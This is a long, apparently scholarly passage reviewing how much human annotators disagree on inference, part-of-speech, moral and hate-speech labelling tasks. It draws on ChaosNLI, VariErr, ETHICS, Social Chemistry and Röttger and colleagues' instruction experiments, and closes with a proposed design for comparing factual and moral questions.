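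Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to search all 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs for words such as "not", "every", "few" and "most", which students of logic regularly get wrong. Logical structure accounted for only a few percent of the variation in entropy between pairs. People disagreed slightly more on average when the second sentence contained such words, but that result depended on how many mistakes the program had made. People can also split three ways for reasons other than logical structure. Told that tourist information offices can be very helpful, 25 people said it follows that some are very unhelpful, 26 said that this is false and 49 said they were undecided.

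### Errors and defensible answers

Unlike these studies, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) asked annotators whether they would stand by their labels. Four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 of the MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. They could give a pair more than one label but had to write a sentence to justify each, and they produced 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, each annotator read all the reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an annotation error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason for it.

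In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the second follows, with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". Another answered that it is false, because the text says 5 or 6 cents. The other two chose "undecided", since the text gives the lowest price and not the highest. In the second round, all four rejected the first answer, including its author, who had presumably misread cents as dollars. Two of the others found the reason for "false" acceptable, but the annotator who had given it withdrew that label too, leaving only "undecided".

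Annotators rejected 11 percent of their own answers, including at least one answer on 188 of the 500 pairs. The pairs initially had an average of 1.76 different labels each. Removing the errors reduced this to 1.50, so errors accounted for roughly a third of the labels beyond the first. For each of the remaining labels, at least one annotator still accepted it on review after also reading the arguments against it.

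Agreement, measured by a version of Krippendorff's alpha that allows several labels per pair, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed answers that annotators had themselves rejected. It reached 0.69 when they kept only answers that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. This last figure is partly a result of the method, because removing answers that most other annotators reject is bound to raise agreement. Whether an answer counts as an error can also depend on who judges it, as in the newspaper pair, where colleagues found "false" defensible even though the annotator who gave that answer judged it an error.

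A label's unpopularity is a poor guide to whether it is an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few of the hundred ChaosNLI workers had chosen them. Only 35 of the 100 least popular labels were errors, and at least one person still judged each of the other 65 correct. Ranking the labels by how few of the other three annotators accepted the reasons given for them put 47 errors in the top 100. A ranking by GPT-4, a 2023 language model that also saw the reasons, put 46 there.

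*From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalyses these judgements to see whether they depended more on the sentence pair or on the annotator. Whether annotators rejected one of their own answers depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the pair, so the error count partly reflects how willing these four people were to reject their own answers. When they judged each other's reasons, the judge's strictness mattered about as much as the pair, and some annotators consistently accepted each other's reasoning more than others did. The study concludes that this task looks more like several coherent viewpoints than one truth with noise. But it had only four annotators, and it warns that two annotators who had picked up the same shortcut would produce the same pattern.

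### Predicting a split, and who is on each side

If people's habits are that stable, a machine should be able to learn them. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning with disagreements ("LeWiDi") in which 15 teams tried to do this. It covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and, using the first-round labels from VariErr, inference. Systems had to predict the label distribution for each item in one task and each named annotator's answer in the other.

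On inference, the best system got individual annotators' labels wrong 12 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. It was a fairly small model trained on every combination of text and annotator, and it beat systems built on large language models, the best of which had an error rate of 23 percent. It also did best at predicting the distribution of labels, with an average distance of 0.23 from the annotators' actual distribution, compared with 0.60 for the baseline. Across all four datasets, the three highest-ranked teams predicted each individual's labels first, then combined those predictions into a distribution. This makes sense if much of the disagreement comes from people applying their own standards consistently.

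The conditions were favourable, though. The same four annotators had labelled everything and appeared in both the training and the test data, and the leading systems used their written explanations. Success at predicting four familiar annotators doesn't show that a system can predict a population. On irony, where 506 people had each labelled a small part of the data, the best system was wrong 29 percent of the time and the baseline 32 percent.

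Language models not trained on a particular group's labels still tend to be more confident than people are. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) finds that models spread their answers over fewer labels than human annotators do on sentences about mathematics. It also cites a 2024 result that, on ordinary sentences, larger models come closer to the human distribution but remain further from it than two groups of people are from each other.

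*In the Eye of the Beholder* tested 13 models that can read both text and images. The best matched the human majority on more than 90 percent of the captions. But one of these, InternVL3.5-4B, fell from 91 to 55 percent when it had to judge from the pictures, and across all the models, uncertainty was only weakly related to human disagreement. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the leading systems may do better. Kohli's experiments showed that training on full distributions also helps.

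### When trained linguists label parts of speech

Inference is an unusually open-ended task. Annotators agree much more on parts of speech, a tightly constrained task in which they mark each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, usually with training and a detailed manual. Alpha for parts of speech was 0.958 in *GiesKaNe* (2025), a German corpus in which agreement fell as annotation moved from the form of the text towards its meaning. Kappa was 0.87 in *Annotating Norwegian Language Varieties on Twitter for Part-of-Speech* (2022).

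Trained annotators with a manual still disagree about how to label some words, mostly for good reason. In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (2014), Plank, Hovy and Søgaard found that annotators confused the same labels with each other in different kinds of text and, to some extent, in different languages. Most of these confusions involved words whose analysis linguists themselves debate. Jiang and de Marneffe mention a typical case, whether "social" in "social media" is a noun or an adjective.

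The Norwegian tweets contain both sorts of disagreement. The manual says to mark the verb "to be" as an auxiliary, but one annotator often marked it as an ordinary verb, which is an error. The words for "up" and "down" are harder to label, because they often act as particles attached to a verb and the manual has no label for particles. Annotators had to call them either adverbs or prepositions, and neither choice was wrong. The team settled such words by discussion, much as the ImageNet annotators decided that a toy gun would count as a gun.

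## How much annotators disagree on moral labels

"Moral labelling" covers three tasks. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) describes a shopper who gets too much change and knowingly leaves with it. An annotator could judge whether this was wrong, judge whether it was worse than some other act, or read an angry tweet about the shopper and name the moral concern it expresses, such as fairness. In the first two tasks, annotators give their own opinion of the conduct. The third is closer to judging what a sentence implies, since someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping the change can still tell that the tweet appeals to fairness.

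### Quarrels and pairs of actions

Lourie and colleagues collected 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 stories from the Reddit forum, with a median of eight per story. In one part of the data, 54 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, 30 percent blamed the story's author, 9 percent blamed nobody, 5 percent blamed everybody, and 2 percent asked for more information. The researchers didn't select stories for being divisive, but people are unlikely to ask strangers about a quarrel when they think the answer is obvious.

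The way the verdicts were collected could raise or lower the measured agreement. Readers can read earlier comments before they vote, which probably makes their verdicts more alike. But when the program that sorted the comments misclassifies one, the error looks like a disagreement.

For the companion set, Lourie and colleagues paired actions from the stories at random. Workers on Mechanical Turk then chose the less ethical action in each of 10,000 pairs. In one pair, the actions were telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers who compared them thought the library remark was worse.

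When people split, no model can agree with all of them. If 60 percent of workers pick one action, a model that picks it too still disagrees with the other 40 percent. Lourie and colleagues estimated a ceiling, the score of an imaginary predictor that knows how people would divide on every item. A few votes per item aren't enough to determine the true split, so they first modeled how splits vary across items. They combined this model with each item's votes to find plausible splits, drew thousands of them, and averaged the predictor's scores. In simulations with known splits, the estimate was never off by more than about 3 percent.

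Because annotators disagreed, the best possible score on F1, which reaches 1 when every prediction is right, was 0.85 for the pairs and 0.71 for the stories. People scored 0.80 on the pairs and 0.49 on the stories. The best models of 2020 came close to the limit on the pairs, with 0.78, but scored about 0.30 on the stories. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models' difficulty with the stories has more to do with following a complicated narrative than with basic ethical judgement.

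**From the ceiling to pairwise disagreement.** Lourie and colleagues also give the ceiling as a cross-entropy. For a predictor that knows every split, this equals the average entropy of the label distributions. On the test pairs it was 0.498, using natural logarithms instead of the base-2 ones that give bits. Let *p* be the share of people who choose the first action, and suppose that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally common. Then

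average entropy = ∫₀¹ −[*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)] d*p* = 0.50

average pairwise disagreement = ∫₀¹ 2*p*(1 − *p*) d*p* = 0.33

The first figure almost equals the published one, so two workers disagreed about a third of the time. The assumption about *p* hardly matters, because any mixture of splits with an average entropy of 0.498 has a pairwise disagreement between 0.32 and 0.36. If two labels are used equally often, a disagreement of 0.33 corresponds to a kappa of 0.33.

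A similar calculation for the stories gives a pairwise disagreement of about 0.43 and a kappa of about 0.29. These estimates are rougher because they depend on an assumption about how the splits vary across five verdicts.

A third is a lot of disagreement for pairs that nobody chose for their difficulty, and it is about the same as the 31 to 35 percent that Shafiei and colleagues found for everyday dilemmas. Some of the disagreement may come from near-ties, because workers had to name a worse action even when both were harmless or equally bad. Vetting workers by their agreement with others would have lowered the disagreement.

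Lourie and colleagues also had 1,000 more people label the same 20 pairs, to see whether a few underlying traits could explain the differences in their answers. Simple models left much of the variation unexplained. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people hold one of a few rival moral outlooks, because 20 two-way choices allow more than a million patterns of answers, and even a correct model couldn't predict exactly which patterns 1,000 people would produce.

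### A dataset built on agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test whether models can predict widely shared moral judgements, so they left out dilemmas. Their dataset, ETHICS, has over 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. For the short commonsense items, workers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. Five other workers relabelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of them agreed.

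This filter often passes scenarios that people disagree about. If people are evenly split on a scenario, at least four of five relabellers will still agree by chance 37.5 percent of the time. If 30 percent of people dissent, the scenario passes 56 percent of the time.

ETHICS also contains long stories from the same Reddit forum that Lourie and colleagues used. Hendrycks and colleagues kept stories that had at least 100 votes and on which at least 95 percent of the votes agreed. In one story that voters found clearly wrong, the narrator pretends to have a job and spends the working day in a public library. A separate set contains about 1,000 stories with divided votes, with 40 to 60 percent on each side. In one of these, the narrator didn't consult a girlfriend who wanted to leave town before accepting a promotion that meant staying for years.

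Selection alone therefore sets the amount of disagreement:

clear stories: at most 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

contested stories: at least 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.48

Both sets come from one forum, where the same kind of reader answers the same question. The votes include upvotes on other people's comments. A widely seen comment can collect hundreds of upvotes, so a verdict with 95 percent of the votes may not be one that 95 percent of readers would have reached independently.

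Models from 2020 were poor at recognising which stories were contested. Given one contested story and one clear one, the best of three models was less confident about the contested story only 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The annotators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. As a check, ten English-speaking workers in India relabelled each short commonsense test item, and their majority matched the original label 93.9 percent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches come from idioms and other misunderstandings. But a majority of ten hides much individual disagreement. If each worker independently matched the label only 75 percent of the time, the majority would match it on about 95 percent of items.

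### Rules of thumb

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) presents 292,000 short rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers wrote them in response to 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of everyday stories. Other workers then labelled each rule in several ways, including rating the action on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

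Forbes and colleagues told workers to record the judgement each rule expressed, even if they disagreed with it, and then to estimate how many people would agree with it. A worker who does not mind people using blenders early in the morning should still record the rule's verdict as "bad". Perfect agreement on this label would show that workers read the rule the same way. The estimates are closer to a measure of moral disagreement, but they are guesses about other people, and a worker who rarely meets people who disagree may guess too high.

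The rules also show that different labels need not conflict. Workers wrote four rules about a person who punched a friend for stealing: it is unacceptable to injure someone, people shouldn't steal, betraying a friend is bad, and wanting revenge is OK. One person could accept all four. If each worker had supplied only one rule, their answers would have looked like a four-way disagreement, as when ImageNet annotators choose between the wedding gown and the picket fence.

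The pool of 137 workers was small for such a large dataset. Of these workers, 89 percent were white and 94 percent had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America.

*Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) asked 612 annotators for their own views on 683 values, rights and duties that might bear on 100 situations. On average, they agreed with 81 percent of them. Two annotators therefore disagreed at most 31 percent of the time (2 × 0.81 × 0.19), and less if the objections were concentrated on a few unpopular values. In 30 percent of cases, annotators also said that the list left out a perspective of theirs, so their high rate of agreement doesn't mean they would have drawn up the same list.

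### The same verdict for different reasons

People can also reach the same verdict on different grounds. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) picked 500 short, clear items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, whose answers seemed to depend on moral considerations. Three annotators from a pool of five labelled each item. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88.1 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.755. Since there were only two options, one of the three annotators must have disagreed with the other two on about 18 percent of the items, even though ETHICS had already been filtered for agreement.

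When annotators judged an action wrong, they also chose one or more of ten principles to explain why, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators as the number of principles both chose, divided by the number at least one of them chose. If one annotator picks harm and respect and another picks only harm, the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap was 0.42 for commonsense items and 0.265 for items about duties.

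Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that annotators disagree. As Machidon and colleagues point out, a harmful act can also be disrespectful, and annotators may mention different things that they would all accept. But the grounds could matter when they judge another case. For example, two people may both object to a broken promise that hurt a friend, one because of the hurt and the other because of the promise itself, and then disagree about a broken promise that hurts no one.

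The study compared people with seven language models. The three strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88 to 89 percent of items. Across all the models, the average overlap with people's principles was 0.35 for commonsense items and 0.235 for duties, not far below the overlap between different people's principles.

The annotators and the models differed more systematically in how often they gave each reason, which a comparison of verdicts alone would miss. One item about duties concerns whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver's excuse is that the car is stolen. All three annotators rejected the excuse, and two called it irrelevant to the duty. Every model also rejected it, but labelled it morally wrong. "Irrelevant" was the annotators' most common assessment of excuses, at 38 percent, while the three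 strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time.

Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that the five annotators share a broadly Central European background. Each annotator also belongs to four of the ten possible pairs, so one unusually strict annotator could noticeably change the agreement rate.

### Naming the moral concern in a text

In psychology, moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Several research groups have trained annotators to find these concerns in social media posts.

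*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) analyses the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which has 35,108 tweets on seven topics. Usually three or four of the 23 trained annotators labelled each tweet. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low to moderate, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

The concerns with the lowest agreement are also the rarest, which makes alpha hard to interpret. Purity appears in 9 percent of annotations and care in 20 percent. Two annotators who marked tweets at random at those rates would disagree on only 17 percent of tweets for purity (2 × 0.093 × 0.907) and 32 percent for care. Actual disagreement should be lower, because agreement was above chance. So even when alpha for purity is low, two annotators can give the same answer on more than four tweets in five, nearly always that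 purity is absent.

The alphas also pool labels from people who never worked on the same material. Ren and colleagues found that some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. They also found that a model that learned each annotator's habits predicted labels better than one that didn't, so carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) has similar labels for 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit forums, based on a newer version of the theory that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Because few comments express moral concerns, the researchers drew about half of the collection from the 5 percent most likely to do so, according to a word-based score. Even so, a majority of a comment's annotators found no moral concern in 63 percent of cases, and a majority chose purity in only 2 percent.

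Twenty-seven undergraduate research assistants trained as annotators for two months. Trager and colleagues then kept the five who performed best, judging partly by how well they agreed with others. Selecting them this way would raise agreement, although annotators were also urged during training not to ignore their own beliefs to match their colleagues. The five leaned liberal and came from families richer than the American average.

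Most of the kappas were low, but the versions adjusted for rare labels were medium to high. With two labels, the adjusted kappa is twice the proportion of agreement, minus 1, so 0.6 means that pairs of annotators agreed 80 percent of the time. Like AC1, it mostly reflects how often annotators agree.

Researchers turn these annotations into single labels in different ways. Trager and colleagues count a concern as present if at least half of a comment's annotators marked it. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), which combines the Twitter and Reddit collections with news articles, counts it as present if at least one annotator did, because the task is subjective and relies on intuition. If one of four annotators links a comment to loyalty, the two rules give opposite labels.

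Agreement also varies by topic. In *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of posts from a Chinese social network, kappa was high for about half of the topics and lower for the rest. The study suggests that the topics with high agreement were more explicitly moral. Some newer datasets don't allow such comparisons. In *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual collection, one graduate student labelled all the Persian text, another the Italian and another the English, so nobody can calculate agreement within those languages.

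*That is Unacceptable* (2025) suggests that people may agree more on what attitude a text expresses than on whether it is acceptable. The paper studies "cancelling", public campaigns to shun someone for perceived misconduct. Average agreement (alpha) was 0.501 for stance and 0.222 for acceptability. The mix of labels may explain part of the gap.

### Photographs, sentences and moral items in one table

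The table below puts these results on the same scale as the earlier ones. Kappas for the photographs assume that all ten categories are equally common, and those for the forum stories in ETHICS assume an even balance of verdicts. A dash means the published figures do not give a kappa for that row.

| Items and source | Options | Labels per item | How researchers chose the items | Pairwise disagreement | Kappa |
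|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, Peterson and colleagues | 10 | About 51 | All CIFAR-10 test photographs | At most 10% | At least 0.89 |
| Photographs, Wei and colleagues | 10 | 3 | All CIFAR-10 training photographs | At least 26% | At most 0.71 |
| Captions and statements, *In the Eye of the Beholder* | 3 | 5 | Statements that earlier annotators found undecided | 27% | – |
| Sentence pairs, Nie and colleagues (original labels) | 3 | 5 | Only pairs with three of five in agreement | 60–70% | – |
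| Paired actions, Lourie and colleagues | 2 | 5, or 10 for test pairs | Random pairs of actions from forum posts | About 33% | About 0.33 |
| Forum stories, Lourie and colleagues | 5 | Median of 8 | Posts asking who was in the wrong | About 43% | About 0.29 |
| Clear forum stories, Hendrycks and colleagues | 2 | At least 100 | At least 95% of votes in agreement | Under 10% | At least 0.81 |
| Contested forum stories, Hendrycks and colleagues | 2 | Not stated | Votes split between 40 and 60% | 48–50% | About 0 |
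| Items from ETHICS, Machidon and colleagues | 2 | 3 | Handpicked from a set filtered for agreement | 12% | 0.76 |
| Everyday dilemmas, Shafiei and colleagues | 2 | 3 | Dilemmas only | 31–35% | 0.30–0.38 |

The table omits the ImageNet studies because they compare teams' conclusions, not individual labellers. Its sentence pairs come from the most divisive 15 percent of their source. The most common label for each got three of five votes, so at least six of the ten pairs of annotators disagree. The way the sentence pairs were selected therefore determines their disagreement rate, as it does for the contested forum stories. For all the sentence pairs in the source, Nie and colleagues report only enough to place the rate between about 9 and 45 percent.

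People don't always disagree more about moral items than factual ones. Machidon and colleagues' annotators disagreed about moral items less than half as often as the hurried workers who labelled photographs of cats and trucks for Wei and colleagues. But the table also doesn't support the claim that moral disagreement is no greater than factual disagreement. Among the moral items, only the paired actions were drawn at random, and their annotators passed a screening, as did those in Peterson and colleagues' study. Workers disagreed about 33 percent of the paired actions, which had two options, and at most 10 percent of Peterson and colleagues' photographs, which had ten options.

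Even those two rows differ in the type of question. Naming the animal in a picture is a classification, while picking the worse of two unrelated acts is a comparison, and comparisons produce near-ties. A closer perceptual match would be showing people two random photographs and asking which animal is farther from the camera. People might well disagree on that more than 10 percent of the time.

The table also has no row for ordinary moral judgement. ETHICS leaves out the cases that divide people, while dilemma sets are designed to include them. Forum posts start from a conflict, and even the paired actions come from posts by people who wondered whether they had done wrong. People would never post about most of what they do in a day, such as holding a door open or paying for lunch. To estimate the ordinary rate of disagreement, researchers could prompt people at random times to record what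 someone near them had just done, then ask others to judge it. They would probably find very little disagreement.

The rows also come from different annotators, who received different pay and instructions. Asking the same annotators both moral and factual questions would remove these differences, but not the effects of item selection.

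## Asking factual and moral questions about the same items

The fairest test would give the same people the same items and change only whether the question is factual or moral, so that a vaguely worded item or a tired reader could affect both answers.

Asking factual and moral questions about the same items would not ensure that the questions are equally hard. For example, a story about a lost wallet may make clear who found it but leave open what the finder should do.

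### Three people and one hundred dilemmas

Shafiei and colleagues studied whether language models treat people less fairly when the models must work out a person's gender and ethnicity from a puzzle instead of reading them in the text. They weren't studying human disagreement, but to score the models they needed to know which option in each dilemma was better for the person described. Their three annotators judged this and also chose an action twice, first from the dilemma alone and then after reading a bad consequence of each option.

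In the dilemma about a teacher whose friend bullies students, the person described is the friend. Staying silent is better for the friend, but most annotators chose to report the bullying.

| Question | Options | Agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa | Dilemmas without a unanimous answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which action is better for the person described? | 2 | 94–98% | 0.92 | 6 |
| Is the description of the person good, bad or neutral? | 3 | 83–89% | 0.71 | 14–21 |
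| Which action should one choose, from the dilemma alone? | 2 | 65–68% | 0.32 | 51 |
| Which action should one choose, after reading the consequences? | 2 | 66–69% | 0.36 | 48 |

The last column is derived from the agreement between pairs of annotators, because when three people choose between two options and aren't unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The annotators split on about half of the dilemmas when they chose an action, but on only six when they judged what was better for the person.

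Lopsided labels can lower kappa, but they don't explain this gap. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

*A*ₑ = (*A*ₒ − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

better for the person: (0.98 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96) = 0.50

which action to choose: (0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.50

Chance agreement was the same for both questions, and the other pairs of annotators give almost identical results.

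The gap also appears in every pair of annotators, so one eccentric annotator didn't produce it. But three people are too few to represent a population, and another three might have split on 30 dilemmas or on 70. They also worked on a shared spreadsheet, and if anyone looked at a colleague's answers, agreement on both questions would look higher than it really was.

The choice of items is a more serious problem. People write dilemmas so that the right action is unclear, but nobody picked these stories because it was unclear what would be good for the person described. In 64 of the 100, that person plays a bad role and the ethically right action isn't the one that benefits them. A bully, for example, is clearly better off if nobody reports the bullying. A collection of stories about whether patients are better off not knowing a diagnosis might narrow the gap or even reverse it. The figures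 show that people can agree on who gains from an action and still disagree about whether to take it, but not that moral questions divide people more in general.

It is also debatable whether the first question is factual, because many philosophers regard what is good for a person as a question of value. On that view, the highest kappa in the table comes from a value judgement, although not a moral one.

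Telling the annotators the consequences of each option barely increased their agreement. If they had disagreed because they imagined different outcomes, this should have made them agree more often. However, each option had a bad consequence, so the added information may not have favoured either side, and people who have already answered may be reluctant to change their minds.

### Does it have the feature, or does it break the rule?

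People may answer a moral question differently simply because they are judging someone's conduct. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented codes, each forbidding three features. One code, for an apartment building, forbids dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance. The others cover clothing, school meals and comments in an online forum. For each code, the researchers picked 2,000 photographs or comments that arguably had at least one forbidden feature.

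One group of Mechanical Turk workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a worker said yes to any feature. Another group read the code, said whether each item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled every item. Since the code depends only on the three features, the two methods should give the same result.

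The questions about features produced more violations in all four sets. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8 percent of the meals but only 3.5 percent of the comments, which chance alone could produce at the threshold they used. Significant differences were generally more common on contentious items, those on which at least 20 percent of the feature-based labels disagreed with the rest. The groups differed significantly on 63 percent of contentious meals.

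Some of the gap could come from combining three answers, because if a worker wrongly says yes to each feature 5 percent of the time, 14 percent of harmless items will become violations (1 − 0.95³). But the gap also appeared for single features. For 11 of the 12, people judging violations were less likely to say that the feature was present. The order of the questions doesn't seem to explain this, because asking for the verdict before or after the features made no significant difference.

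The people who saw the code also knew why they were looking at the items, and "high skin exposure" may mean something different at an office than at a party. A third group therefore labelled features after learning the purpose, such as finding clothes suitable for an office or school. Their labels still differed from the verdicts in all four sets.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Wrongly finding a violation may harm the dog's owner, whereas wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it. If this is right, the two groups applied different standards of evidence, much as annotators of sentence pairs differ over how likely a statement must be before it "follows". The effect doesn't seem to be specific to morality, since it was larger for dogs and school meals than for comments, where the code forbids threats and abuse.

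People disagreed considerably on both kinds of question, but a gap between average answers doesn't show which question divided them more. Suppose 90 percent of people see fried food on a plate, and 70 percent find a violation. Pairwise disagreement is then higher for the verdict:

features: 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

verdict: 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

If the shares were 30 and 10 percent, the figures would swap places, although the gap in the averages would still be 20 points. Different people answered the two questions, so the study can't show whether any individual would have answered inconsistently.

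When Balagopalan and colleagues taught a machine the facts and then applied a rule, instead of training it on moral labels, it found more violations than people did. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels.

### The same posts under different instructions

In that study, everyone who gave a verdict had the same rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, measured what happens when people have to supply their own rule. They randomly divided 60 British workers into three groups of 20 and asked them to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They deliberately chose difficult posts, on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

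The first group, given own-view instructions, was asked, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and told to disregard what others might think. The second group, given guideline instructions, used a detailed document to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and was told to set their own feelings aside. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a one-sentence definition, which counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group or its members.

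Under own-view instructions, pairs of annotators disagreed on 26 percent of the posts, and kappa was 0.20. With the detailed guidelines, they disagreed on 6 percent, and kappa was 0.78. The short definition didn't reduce disagreement, which was 28 percent, with a kappa of 0.15. The mix of labels can't explain the difference in kappa between the own-view instructions and the detailed guidelines, because the published figures imply that the rarer label made up similar shares of answers, about 20 percent and 17 percent respectively.

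The guidelines needn't have changed anyone's opinion. A worker in the second group could find a post hateful but label it "not hateful" because it didn't meet the criteria. People in the first group had to decide for themselves what counts as hateful, while the second group could look it up. Instructions can therefore create agreement by settling which standard to use. The third group's short definition left the standard largely open, since people still had to decide what counts as "abusive". Röttger and colleagues found no systematic difference between the posts that divided the first group and those that divided the third, and conclude that people with few instructions tend to fall back on their own views.

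The guidelines probably also settled some borderline cases, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this. Even long guidelines leave gaps. Röttger and colleagues point out, for example, that extensive legal definitions of hate speech still leave room for interpretation.

Changing the instructions reduced disagreement by 20 percentage points with no change in subject. This is close to the 23-point difference in disagreement between Peterson and colleagues' photographs and Lourie and colleagues' paired actions. Comparisons between datasets can therefore mislead when their instructions differ. A factual task with a long manual, like the one linguists use to label parts of speech, will show much less disagreement than a moral task that asks for opinions without one, as r/AmItheAsshole does, even if the two subjects are equally divisive.

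Both studies call one of their conditions "descriptive", but they mean different things by it. Röttger and colleagues use the word for instructions that ask annotators for their own view. Balagopalan and colleagues use it for questions about features, and in that sense they consider all of the hate-speech labels descriptive, including those made under guidelines. Readers who assume that "descriptive" means "factual" could easily misread either result.

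### Other questions about shared items

In *That is Unacceptable*, the study of public shaming, the same people answered an interpretive question and a moral one. The 57 annotators watched a news video about each of six celebrities and then read viewers' comments. For each comment, they said whether it attacked the celebrity, defended them or was neutral, and rated how unacceptable it was from 1 to 4. They agreed much less about unacceptability. Both questions had the same annotators and comments, so differences in those can't explain the gap, but the number of options might, since the first question had three and the second had four.

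The factual labels often did not predict the moral ratings. In the comments about one novelist, 68 percent of the labels were "defend", but the average rating for unacceptability was among the higher ones because many of the comments attacked actors who had criticised the novelist. The researchers also sorted annotators into two groups by their answers to a questionnaire about their moral concerns. Both groups gave an average rating of 2.03 overall, but they differed on particular celebrities.

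The evaluative question can also be the easier one. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, had five annotators compare 242 pairs of short phrases, such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". The annotators agreed more on which version was better (alpha = 0.977) than on what kind of standard separated the two, such as morality, prudence or etiquette (alpha = 0.738). However, the researchers wrote the pairs to be clear, whereas the dilemmas used by Shafiei and colleagues were meant to be hard. Only 89 of the pairs were about morality, and the classification question had more possible answers than the evaluative one.

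Agreement can also be low on factual questions about the same items. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral with a kappa of 0.50. Kappa averaged 0.71 for whether a tweet contained adult content, but only 0.25 for whether it was a scam. Whether something is a scam depends on facts that the tweet may not reveal, and if scams are rare, their rarity alone could lower kappa.

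*Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) had people rate replies to hateful posts on several criteria. They agreed most on how well a reply corrected false claims, with a kappa of only 0.35.

Answers also depend on whose opinion the question asks for. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated pictures and how harmful they thought others would find them. Participants consistently expected others to find the pictures more harmful than they did themselves. For a picture generated from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", some thought the paint looked like blood, and one commented that people would think so without an explanation. A study that asked people to predict others' answers to the moral question but to give their own answers to the factual one would be comparing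 two different tasks.

### A design for the missing experiment

None of these studies varies both the question and the instructions. Röttger and colleagues varied only the instructions, on a topic close to morality, so we don't know whether guidelines would have reduced disagreement on a factual question as much. The following experiment would vary both.

The researchers would need two sets of short descriptions of conduct. The first would describe 300 everyday events, recorded at random times as suggested earlier, to measure how much people ordinarily disagree.

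The second set would contain 100 events on which pilot annotators had split about as often over a factual question as over a moral one. Researchers could use it to test whether factual and moral disagreements respond differently to the same treatment, without the imbalance in the dilemmas used by Shafiei and colleagues. They couldn't use it to measure the amount of disagreement, because they would have fixed that in advance.

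Annotators would answer yes or no to three questions about each item. Suppose a phone lights up on a table, and its owner's sister reads the message. Annotators would say whether she read it on purpose, whether reading it was unwise, and whether it was wrong. The second question helps because a gap in disagreement between the first and third might come from evaluating conduct in general rather than from morality. All three would ask for the annotator's own judgement, not a guess about other people's.

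**Instructions.** Half of the annotators would be asked for their own view on every question, and the other half would be given guidelines for every question. The factual guideline might be to answer yes only if the text states or clearly implies that she chose to read the message. The moral guideline might be to treat reading any private message without permission as wrong. Annotators could also record which guideline they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. This would show whether people who gave the same answer had relied on the same rule.

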